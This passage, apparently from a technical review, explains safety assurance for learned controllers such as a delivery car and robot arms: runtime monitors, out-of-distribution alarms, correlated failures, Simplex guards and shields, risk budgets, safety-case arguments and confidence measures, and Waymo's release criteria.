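A stationary car is not always safe. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car that must not collide with pedestrians unless its speed is zero. This requirement treats a stationary car as safe, which is reasonable in a car park. But suppose the delivery car is on a street, followed 8 metres behind by a van whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the van travels nearly 17 metres before its driver brakes, and it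 hits the car. Braking at 2 m/s² would avoid that collision, but the car would need 36 metres to stop. An earlier alarm therefore also reduces the harm from false alarms, because it leaves room for a gentler fallback. Even after a gentle stop, the car may be standing on a tram line or just beyond a blind bend.

Railways have an easier fallback than aircraft because a train can stop and wait, while an aircraft needs a fallback that keeps it flying. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. If they disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to continue flying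 and land.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assumed the worst case for critical flight functions, in which no safe shutdown state exists and no higher authority can cope with the loss. They therefore counted a detected failure as a failure. This sets $f = 1$ in the formula, so even a monitor that detects every failure removes no risk.

### What out-of-distribution alarms caught in time

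*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detecting unfamiliar situations makes a reinforcement-learning system safer. A simulated robot arm was trained to pick up a box and move it to a target. In normal conditions it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs and never dropped the box dangerously, meaning onto the floor or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. The researchers then created five altered versions of the task, ran the same policy 100 times in each, and applied three detectors. One measures the distance to the nearest training states, one predicts several states ahead from the recent history, and one predicts the next state from the current state and action.

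The detectors scored about the same on AUROC, the measure used in the Moon-landing comparison, with averages of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. But an alarm that comes after the box has fallen counts as much toward AUROC as one that comes before.

Haider and colleagues therefore replayed each dangerous run and froze the arm at earlier and earlier moments, until they found the last one at which freezing still prevented the drop. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came before that moment:

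| Change to the task | Dangerous drops in 100 runs | Preventable by freezing | Flagged in time by nearest states | Flagged in time by next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 83% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 10% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 58% | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 92% | 75% |
| Box already moving | 68 | 27 | 18% | 29% |

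Freezing the arm could have prevented 151 of the 198 drops, so a perfect detector with this fallback would have reduced drops about fourfold. Based on the percentages, next-state prediction, the best of the three detectors, could have prevented about 122, a 2.6-fold reduction. It flagged an average of 65% of the drops in time over the five changes, and the other two flagged 52% and 55%.

The detectors missed different things because they respond to different signs. The robot observes positions and motion but not weight, so a heavy box looks ordinary until the arm starts to lift it. A box near the table's edge is in an unusual position from the start, so it is easy to detect by comparison with the training states. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) note in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that earlier research had not agreed on what counts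 as out-of-distribution in reinforcement learning. Developers have to decide which kinds of change they expect before choosing a detector, and that detector may not help with other kinds.

Averaged over the five changes, the three detectors raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases that didn't need an alarm. With the box near the edge, the policy completed its task in 89 of 100 runs, so many of those alarms would have stopped a robot that was about to succeed. Haider and colleagues never ran a detector and the fallback together, and they didn't measure harm from false alarms, so their results bear on the first two terms of the formula but not the third.

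They set each threshold so that 99% of normal moments passed. This is common in research, but a car that makes 36,000 decisions an hour could then have 360 false alarms an hour. At the harm rate assumed above, 360 separate interventions an hour would cause 3,600 harms per million hours, more than three times as many as the policy alone.

### Why the failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the policy takes an unsafe action once in a million decisions, and the monitor is wrong 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives one missed unsafe action in 100 million decisions, which is correct only if the monitor is as accurate on unsafe actions as on safe ones.

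Eckhardt and Lee analysed this problem for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all such programs that fail on input $x$. If engineers pick two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, this is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives only the first term on the right and omits the variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often on average than multiplication predicts, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated.

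Multiplying failure rates can greatly underestimate how often two programs fail together when a few inputs cause all the failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on about one in 5,000 inputs. Multiplying the rates for two programs gives a joint failure on about 4 inputs in 100 million, but the actual rate in the example is about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times as high. If one program has failed, the other has about a 3% chance of failing too, instead of 0.02%. A majority vote among five programs improves reliability about 100-fold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent.

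Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. In a further million tests, six programs never failed and the worst failed about 1% of the time. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

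Four programmers separately made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Attending the same university did not explain the joint failures, since the shared faults examined so far all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one application and might not extend to others.

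A policy and its monitor do different jobs, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance. If $\theta_\pi(x)$ is the chance that the policy acts unsafely on $x$, and $\theta_M(x)$ is the chance that the monitor would miss it, then

$$E[\theta_\pi\theta_M] = E[\theta_\pi]\,E[\theta_M] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_\pi,\theta_M).$$

Suppose 1% of the delivery car's scenes are hard, and half of its unsafe actions occur in them. The monitor would miss 2% of unsafe actions in easy scenes and 60% in hard ones. Its miss rate would be 2.6% averaged over scenes, but $m$ is the average over unsafe actions, which would be 31%.

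A monitor trained on the policy's own data is especially likely to have this problem. If the recordings contain no rain capes, neither network learns to recognise one. If the labels mark a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre as acceptable, both networks learn to accept it. Some sharing is useful, since a monitor that measures distance from the training data needs those data. It may flag the rain cape, but not the overtaking manoeuvre, which resembles the training data.

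Sharing a component can be worse than sharing data. In the self-parking car that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe, the emergency brake acts when the learned object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the brake doesn't act, so the brake's miss rate for those pedestrians is 100%. A separate radar would help because low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. If the monitor does best where the policy does worst, the covariance is negative and the pair fails less often than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

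Developers could avoid this question by measuring $m$ directly on unsafe actions. They could show with 95% confidence that $m$ is below 6% if the monitor caught 49 out of 49. At one unsafe action per 1,000 hours, collecting 49 takes about 49,000 hours of driving. By the $3/r$ rule from the section on testing, showing directly that missed unsafe actions occur less than 60 times per million hours takes 50,000 hours. Splitting the claim into the rate of unsafe actions and $m$ therefore saves almost no driving. Developers can save time by provoking unsafe actions in simulation, but those actions have to resemble the ones on the street.

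### Guards that need no uncertainty score

Instead of asking whether the policy is likely to be wrong, a guard can ask whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the machine safe. The Simplex architecture is built on this idea. At each decision:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A model of the machine computes every state that the action could lead to before the next decision.
3. If the backup could keep the machine safe from all those states, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the backup takes over.

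If the machine starts in a state that the backup can handle, it stays in one, whatever the policy proposes. Suppose the delivery car approaches a stopped van at 40 km/h. It covers 1.1 metres between decisions and needs 15.8 metres to stop. At 18 metres from the van, the policy may hold its speed for another step. At 16.5 metres, one more step would leave the car too close to stop in time, so the backup brakes. If the model is right, the switch comes while braking still works, so engineers don't have to measure whether it comes in time.

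Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* that the original Simplex design used a verified linear controller as its backup. Engineers calculated an ellipse of states from which that controller could recover. The ellipse is usually much smaller than the true set of recoverable states, so the backup takes over more often than necessary. Later designs use reachability analysis to enlarge the calculated set, but their backup only keeps the machine safe and can no longer complete the task.

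A shield applies a similar check to systems with a finite number of states. In a classical shield, as *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes it, engineers write a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, and a program computes in advance which actions are acceptable in each state. The model is usually pessimistic, which limits these shields to known surroundings or simple rules.

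A control-barrier filter adjusts the policy's action instead of replacing the whole controller. It can use the barrier function from the section on proofs, $B = 1-d^2$, where $d$ is the delivery car's distance from the lane centre in metres. If the policy moves the car outwards at speed $v$, $B$ changes at a rate of $-2dv$. The filter might let $B$ fall no faster than $B$ per second, which requires

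$$v \le \frac{1-d^2}{2d}.$$

At 0.2 metres from the centre, the filter lets the car drift outwards at up to 2.4 m/s. At 0.8 metres the limit is 0.225 m/s, and at 1 metre it is zero. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 0.2 metres and reduces it to 0.225 m/s at 0.8 metres.

Zhong and colleagues extend the approach to machines with random disturbances. They call it a sandbox, after the computer-security practice of isolating untrusted programs. A "safety advisor" computes the action most likely to satisfy the safety rule, and a supervisor accepts the untrusted controller's action only if the probability of satisfying the rule stays high enough. Their running example is a car following another whose speed changes unpredictably. The rule can also depend on past events, as in "once a pedestrian has appeared at the crossing, wait until she has left it".

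Like the collision-probability bound for VerticalCAS, this calculation divides the state space into cells and becomes impractical with many variables. Zhong and colleagues therefore build the sandbox on a simplified model with fewer variables and include the resulting error in the guarantee.

### Dividing a risk budget among steps

When outcomes are partly random, no backup may be certain to work, so Goodall and Belardinelli limit how much risk the policy's actions may take. Let $\epsilon$ be the highest acceptable probability that a run ever breaks the safety rule. Engineers divide it into step budgets whose sum is at most $\epsilon$:

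$$\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \cdots \le \epsilon.$$

At step $t$, the shield estimates the probability that the run will ever break the rule if the machine takes the proposed action once and then follows the backup policy. If that probability is below $\epsilon_t$, the machine takes the action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

Goodall and Belardinelli state that the combined system then breaks the rule with probability at most $\epsilon$, whatever the policy proposes. The theorem assumes that the backup alone would keep this probability below $\epsilon$ from every starting state. Finding such a backup for a car may be most of the difficulty.

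The stated bound also seems to leave out some of the backup's risk. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and the first step carries a 0.9% risk that even the backup can't avoid. If the first step's budget is 0.1%, the shield uses the backup, which still incurs the 0.9% risk. The policy's later actions can then use the remaining 0.9% of the budget, so the total risk can approach 1.8%. Engineers could avoid this by subtracting the backup's starting risk from $\epsilon$ before dividing the rest among steps.

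The simplest division gives each of $T$ steps $\epsilon/T$. For an hour of driving with a limit of one death in 10 million hours, each of the 36,000 decisions gets a risk budget of about 2.8 in a million million, the same as the strictest figure in the first section. For runs with no fixed end, the budgets must shrink over time. One series in *RECREG* gives 61% of $\epsilon$ to the first step and 0.006% to the hundredth, so after ten seconds almost any risky action would trigger the backup.

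Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal budgets too conservative, so they update a single remaining budget. Suppose an action carries a 0.1% risk of breaking the rule immediately and a 0.3% risk of breaking it later. Subtracting the full 0.4% would count the later risk twice, because the shield will include it again at the next step. They therefore subtract only the 0.1% and adjust the remaining budget to reflect that the run has not broken the rule so far.

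The shield also needs the correct probabilities. In one version, engineers know them. In another, the system estimates them from experience, and the number of times it must try every action in every state grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps within which danger becomes apparent, and $\epsilon'$ is the error allowed in the estimated risk. For a toy street with 1,000 states, 20 steps and an allowed error of 0.1%, this expression is 400 billion, leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor. A third version learns the risk directly, and its guarantee holds once learning has converged.

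On four small test problems with required safety probabilities of 95% to 99%, the version with known probabilities kept between 95.1% and 100% of runs safe. The 95.1% result was just under its target of 96%, but within the measurement error. This version earned more reward than a competing shield on all four problems. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version with neural networks, which reduced violations in the Atari game Seaquest while still scoring well. In the neural-network version, the backup is also a neural network, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned model of the game.

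### What the simpler proof costs

The main attraction of these guards is that they require no proof about the policy. Zhong and colleagues stress that their guarantee holds for controllers trained by any method, and the theorem in *RECREG* also applies to any policy. Developers could retrain the delivery car's network every night without redoing the proof. Haider and colleagues describe a 2019 design whose creators claimed that only the fallback would need certification. But the creators left the monitor's design for later, and a certified fallback removes no risk if the monitor never activates it.

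The proof now depends on the model of the machine and its surroundings. On an icy street, the delivery car might brake at only 2 m/s², so stopping from 40 km/h would take 36 metres instead of 16. A guard designed for dry roads would switch to braking 20 metres too late. Haider and colleagues criticise research on shields and barrier functions because the methods are tested almost entirely in the conditions used for training, where such an error doesn't show.

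Assuming the worst makes the car less useful. If the guard always allows for ice, a car that can see only 16 metres ahead at a corner has to slow to about 25 km/h, even on a dry day. Allowing for a pedestrian behind every parked van would slow it further. These losses are easy to overlook in a safety calculation, but they affect whether people will want the car.

The guard also needs an estimate of the state. The Simplex calculation takes the distance to the stopped van as given, but on the street a sensor must measure it, and often a neural network must classify the object as a van. If the guard uses the same camera and network as the policy, perception errors again affect both, even if the backup code is correct.

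A sound guard makes $m$ and $f$ zero for the hazards in its model, as long as the model holds. If 6% of unsafe actions occur when the model is wrong, and the guard fails each time, missed actions again cause 60 harms per million hours. But if the car measures weaker braking during an ordinary stop than the model assumes, the guard can allow a longer stopping distance before the next emergency.

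## How is the evidence joined into a safety case?

Suppose the delivery car's developers have a clean road record, a simulated collision rate, a proof about braking distance and a measured miss rate for the monitor. Each result covers some hazards under its own assumptions, and the four together may still leave a gap. In the safety case, engineers must show how the results fit together and why they support the claim that residual risk is acceptable.

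### The parts of an argument

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose main shapes Bragg and Habli explain. A rectangle contains a goal, which is a claim the argument must support. A rounded rectangle contains context, such as the streets the claim covers. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which is the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals below it. A diamond marks a goal that still needs support. Assumptions go in ovals, and circles at the bottom of the diagram refer to evidence, such as a test report.

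Eilers and colleagues drew part of such an argument for the claim that the residual risk of colliding with obstacles is sufficiently low. Their strategy was to identify what could make the policy choose badly and to present measures against each cause, both in development and in operation. For the delivery car, a simplified argument of this kind might be:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
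| Goal 1 | The residual risk of collision is sufficiently low | Goals 2, 3 and 4 |
| Context | Forty named streets, daylight, no snow; at most one death in 10 million hours | |
| Assumption | The sensors are as accurate as their specification | |
| Strategy | Argue over each cause of wrong actions and the measures against it | |
| Goal 2 | The developers have found the important causes | Hazard analysis, records of surprises on the road |
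| Goal 3 | The policy avoids familiar obstacles often enough | Closed-loop tests |
| Goal 4 | The car stops in time when the policy can't handle an unfamiliar obstacle | Miss rate of the uncertainty estimator, braking tests |

The uncertainty estimator belongs under Goal 4. A low miss rate doesn't establish that goal by itself, because the fallback has to work too. In their gridworld experiment, Eilers and colleagues assumed that the agent would avoid the unknown obstacle after every alarm, so their results are evidence about missed alarms but not about the fallback.

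Goals 3 and 4 also have to share the limit for Goal 1. Without a written argument, two teams could each use the whole limit.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the argument. Eilers and colleagues point out that the description of the operating domain may be incomplete, which would undermine the context. Tests may miss unknown corner cases, which would undermine the evidence. The inference to Goal 1 could also fail if the developers overlooked a cause of collisions, such as a reward that lets the car pass too close to cyclists in its sensor's blind spot.

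### Repeating the analysis until the argument holds

The first version of the argument will usually have gaps, so Burton proposes building it in a loop. The developers measure how often the system breaks its safety requirements and compare that rate with the acceptance criterion. They look for the weaknesses behind the failures, such as poor accuracy in rain, and for the causes of those weaknesses, such as missing training data. They can then catch some errors during operation, for example by checking the camera against a radar, and prevent others by changing the training data or shrinking the operating domain. Then they measure again.

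Some invented figures for missed pedestrians show how one round leads to the next:

| Cause | Misses per million encounters | Share the radar catches | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective clothing | 40 | 95% | 2 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden by a parked van | 10 | 30% | 7 |

Reflective clothing is the bigger problem without the radar. Once the radar is added, most of the remaining misses involve hidden pedestrians, so the developers might next lower the car's speed beside parked vans. Burton uses the term "diagnostic coverage" for the share of errors that the radar catches, and sets a separate target for each kind of error. The radar's average coverage here is 82%, which alone wouldn't show how poorly it detects hidden pedestrians.

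Even after many rounds, inferring the failure rate on real streets from these results requires what Burton calls a "leap of faith", which the evidence should make as small as possible. He also expects that many applications will have no convincing safety argument until their developers narrow the system's task or operating domain.

### Six stages for reinforcement learning

Burton had in mind networks that learn from labelled examples. Researchers at the University of York designed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) with the same kind of network in mind. It is a method for producing arguments and evidence while developers build a learned component. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and named the result AMLAS-RL.

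Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal. It must avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight "unsafe zones", which could damage its cargo. The policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. The vehicle's energy lasts for 250 time steps. The six stages are:

1. *Safety scoping.* The developers describe the vehicle and its surroundings and set its safety requirements. It must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.
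2. *Safety requirements.* The developers translate these into requirements for the policy. They remain unchanged here because the policy controls the whole vehicle.
3. *Data management.* Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, so the developers plan how the simulator will generate relevant, accurate, balanced and complete experience. They also plan their own tests, while a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see.
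4. *Model learning.* The developers design the reward, train the policy and run their tests.
5. *Verification.* The separate team carries out its plan.
6. *Deployment.* The developers test the policy in the complete vehicle and record the sequences of actions that lead to failures.

Each stage adds part of the argument and the evidence for it. If any stage fails, the developers may have to return to an earlier one.

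The example also shows how a requirement can get lost between stages. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. It doesn't include the 20-step limit, so the 21st step in an unsafe zone carries the same 0.1 penalty as the first.

### Did the vehicle meet its requirements?

Imrie and colleagues report these results:

| | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
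|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | no more than 20 in a mission | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | no more than 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

They concluded that the vehicle met its requirements in general but not when it started near the obstacle, and advised going back to stage 3. The separate verification plan was useful because it found a problem where the developers' own 1,000 tests had shown none. But the figures support only a weaker conclusion.

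The 60.8% success rate comes from 304 successes in 500 missions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 65%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59%, which fails the 60% requirement, would do at least this well in about 22% of such tests. If the true rate were exactly 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 missions for even a 50% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%.

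The 57.6% is just as inconclusive. Its interval is about 51% to 64%, so the test doesn't show that the vehicle's true rate near the obstacle is below 60%. The requirement also doesn't specify whether the 60% must hold for every kind of start or only on average.

The requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the results are averages. If 90% of missions spent 5 steps there and 10% spent 110, the average would be 15.5, yet one mission in ten would exceed the limit more than fivefold. An average of 23.5, however, means that at least one mission near the obstacle exceeded the limit.

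The evidence is strongest for random starts, where the interval for the collision rate, about 4% to 8%, is entirely below the 10% limit. Near the obstacle, the interval is about 5% to 12%, so the true rate there could be above the limit.

The verification team also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, and planned to check the requirements with the program PRISM. The paper defines state 2 of the model as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but its formulas for the requirements swap the two. As printed, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The reported results, 60.4% goals and 5.8% collisions, suggest that only the printed formulas are wrong, but an assessor would have to check what PRISM computed. The formula for unsafe zones also gives an average rather than the probability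 that the vehicle spends more than 20 steps in them. The team could compute that probability by adding a count of those steps to the model's state.

Another problem with going back to stage 3 is that the developers now know the verification team tests runs that start near the obstacle, so they may train specifically for those runs. To find the next weakness, the verification team would need tests that the developers haven't seen.

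### Doubt about the argument itself

Even a small doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk that it estimates. Suppose the delivery car's safety case supports a rate of one death in 10 million hours, and engineers are 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it is flawed, the true rate might be a hundred times higher. The expected number of deaths in 10 million hours is then

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.99.$$

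The 1% doubt about the argument has doubled the risk.

Engineers can describe such doubt by counting defeaters. Eilers and colleagues refer to Baconian probability, which grades an argument by how many of its possible defeaters engineers have eliminated. If they have listed ten and eliminated eight, the grade is eight out of ten. This doesn't mean the claim is 80% likely to be true, because the two remaining defeaters could be trivial or fatal. The grade also falls to eight out of eleven if a reviewer thinks of another defeater, even though the car is no more dangerous.

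*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, calls for recording the defeaters in the case itself, along with how engineers dealt with them. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to judge such a case. Assessors first check that each claim follows from the claims below it and that the evidence is good enough. They then look for defeaters and either refute each one or show that it poses a negligible risk, aiming for an argument that no credible new information would overturn. They estimate the remaining doubt numerically only after these checks.

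To judge a piece of evidence $E$ for a claim $C$, assessors can compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

A robot that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of succeeding in all of 20 trials, while one that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance. Twenty straight successes are only 2.3 times as probable for the better robot, so they are weak evidence that a robot's failure rate is 1% rather than 5%. A hundred straight successes would be about 62 times as probable for the better robot.

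### Putting a number on confidence

Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it, the usual formulas are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies these formulas to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief is 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. With a tenth as much data, uncertainty would be about ten times larger. Herd and Heinemann then added some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality.

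This belief nearly equals the share of cones that the network found, and does not measure the probability that this share is high enough. If the requirement were to find 99% of cones, the same record would be strong evidence that the network fails it, but the formula would still give a belief of 0.956.

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Most proposers had supported their technique with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway varied the examples where they could, and found implausible results for nine of the twelve.

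For example, one of the techniques calculates confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and in its proof. With equal weights, a perfect specification and a worthless proof would give a middling score, even though the proof provides no reason to believe that the computation is correct. Graydon and Holloway concluded that numerical techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. They thought this would require controlled experiments or historical studies, because a few worked examples can't show that a technique is reliable.

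Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples don't affect their own method. An argument with a worthless proof, for instance, should fail the logical check before anyone calculates a number. They add that words can mislead too, as when people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. But they acknowledge that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

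The history of Bloomfield and Rushby's method partly supports the critics. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports an earlier version of the reply, which relied partly on the calculations being conservative. One calculation multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, so 20 independent claims at 95% each give 36% for the top claim. A more cautious one adds up the doubts, which total 100% for the same claims and leave a guaranteed confidence of 0%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, because the results are always low and depend very little on the structure of the argument. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several supporting claims. For example, using both testing and code analysis to rule out the same fault can raise confidence.

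Avoiding known counterexamples doesn't show that the new numbers are accurate, so there is still reason to validate them. But Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and weigh the cost of more evidence, and their main tests are still logical soundness and the search for defeaters. Used this way, the numbers can be less accurate than if they decided approval. If confidence in Goal 4 is much lower than in Goal 3, the developers know where to work next, even if both numbers are somewhat wrong. A regulator who approved every car with a score above 95% would need much better evidence of what 95% means.

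### Assurance after release

Bragg and Habli argued in 2018 that assurance for reinforcement learning has to continue during operation. Their top goal is that the system is acceptably safe, which developers must support by showing that it is in a safe configuration and can change its behaviour safely as it learns. If it can't change safely, it must be able to move safely into a fail-safe state that limits its functions. They left the evidence for these goals to later work. They wanted monitoring to include both leading indicators, which give warning before an accident, and lagging ones, such as accident counts. They also raised the possibility of a system writing and updating its own safety case, which they called "highly contentious".

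AMLAS-RL supplies much of the detail that this outline lacked, but mostly for the period before release. Herd and Heinemann come closer to assurance during operation by attaching a measurable safety indicator to a claim and updating confidence in that claim while the vehicle drives. In their simulation, a camera frame violates the indicator's limit if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. The method processes ten frames at a time. Confidence rises slightly after ten good frames and falls immediately after a bad one.

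The drop is deliberately larger than standard probability theory would give. Suppose one of the latest ten frames is bad. Adding those ten results to the original 2,440 would leave belief at about 0.956. The method then moves some of that belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the ten frames alone, which is 1/12. If it moved exactly 1/12 of the belief, belief would fall to about 0.88. The result is useful as a warning, but it no longer estimates how often the network detects cones.

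The indicator also relies on the simulator for the position of every cone. A car on the street has no record of which cones it missed, so its developers would need a different indicator, such as how often the camera and radar disagree. Herd and Heinemann also assume that each group of ten frames is independent of the others, which is unlikely while the same roadworks are in view.

Data from operation can test some parts of a safety case much faster than others. A fleet of 100 delivery cars, each driving ten hours a day, covers 1,000 hours a day. If the safety case assumes that a child runs out once in 1,000 hours, the fleet should encounter about 30 such events a month, and its operator would soon notice if there were 90. Confirming the car's limit requires 30 million hours without a death, which would take the same fleet about 82 years. Continuous assurance is therefore better at exposing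 false assumptions than at confirming the top claim.

The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. Monitors would check those assumptions during operation, so that developers would know which claims to re-examine when an assumption failed. For example, new street lighting may not make the delivery car unsafe, but it can invalidate the data used to set an alarm threshold. The system's owner also needs to know when the policy changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an outside supplier may update a model without telling the owner, so the safety case may no longer apply to the model in use.

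*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that earlier methods for updating safety cases during operation generally lack a strong connection to the proofs and other verification results from development. It also describes research on software that modifies the safety argument after detecting a hazard, which is a step towards the self-updating safety case that Bragg and Habli imagined. If the policy wrote that case, it would probably leave out its own blind spots. For example, a network that doesn't recognise a person in a rain cape would have no basis for listing rain capes as a defeater.

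## What do developers and authorities accept today?

In the United States, the company that builds an automated car largely decides whether its finished safety case is good enough. Some states require permits, but no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at Covington.

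### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it puts a new release on the road. All nine authors work for Waymo, so this is a company's account of itself. The criteria fall into four groups:

| What they measure | Criteria | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether engineers have controlled the hazards in the design | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Share of planned safety analyses completed |
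| How often and how badly the car would crash | Predicted collision risk; collision-avoidance testing; high-severity assessment | Collisions per million miles, against a human benchmark |
| How the car behaves around others | Rules of the road; vulnerable road users; impeded progress | How long the car holds up other vehicles |
| What happens to known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Number of serious issues still open |

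For *predicted collision risk*, engineers estimate how many collisions the new release would have per million miles at each level of severity. They combine data on actual collisions with simulations of what the new release would have done in recorded collisions and near misses. Suppose earlier releases of the delivery car had 500 such events in 10 million miles, and the new release collides in 20 of them in simulation. The predicted rate is then 2 collisions per million miles. Reviewers compare this rate with those of human drivers and earlier releases, and consider how sure they are of the difference.

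This makes miles driven by old releases useful for judging a retrained policy, but the 500 events come from situations that the old releases got into. If the new release follows cyclists more closely, the recordings won't contain the dangerous moments this causes. Waymo also uses test data from the new release, which could reveal the change if the tests include enough cyclists.

*Collision-avoidance testing* covers conflicts that other road users start, such as a car cutting in. Waymo compares its software with a reference driver, for example a model of an unimpaired person watching the conflict, which is a higher standard than the average human driver. It scores each scenario by whether the software does better or worse than the reference, based on whether a collision occurs and how likely an injury is. Waymo then grades the scenarios in groups, with a different minimum score for each group.

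Suppose a group has 100 scenarios, and the software does better in 25, worse in 10 and equally well in the rest. The net score is +15, which may pass. Grading by group avoids the drawback that Myers and Saigol identified, where a developer has to copy the reference driver's decisions in every scenario. But a group could pass despite a weakness, for example if all ten worse results involved children on scooters. Waymo's separate review of pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users may catch such a weakness.

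In the *high-severity assessment*, Waymo looks for situations that could lead to serious injury. Reviewers ask whether the tests cover the foreseeable ones, how the software performs in them, and how often engineers are still discovering new ones. The last question is similar to the one that the Good–Turing estimate answers in the section on simulation, but Waymo answers it qualitatively. Waymo prioritizes situations that make up more than a certain share of their group, but the paper doesn't disclose that share, writing only "X%".

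The paper also leaves out all its other targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measurements to use, and then on minimum benchmarks. They also say that nobody can currently add up the risks from all sources into one fully quantitative total. Waymo's reviewers therefore combine the twelve results by judgement. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event can block a release and has done so.

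Three groups inside Waymo share the release decision. Each criterion has an owner, a technical expert who proposes targets and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets, which Waymo fixes before each evaluation starts. This makes it harder to lower a target after a bad result, but outsiders can't check whether the target was strict enough.

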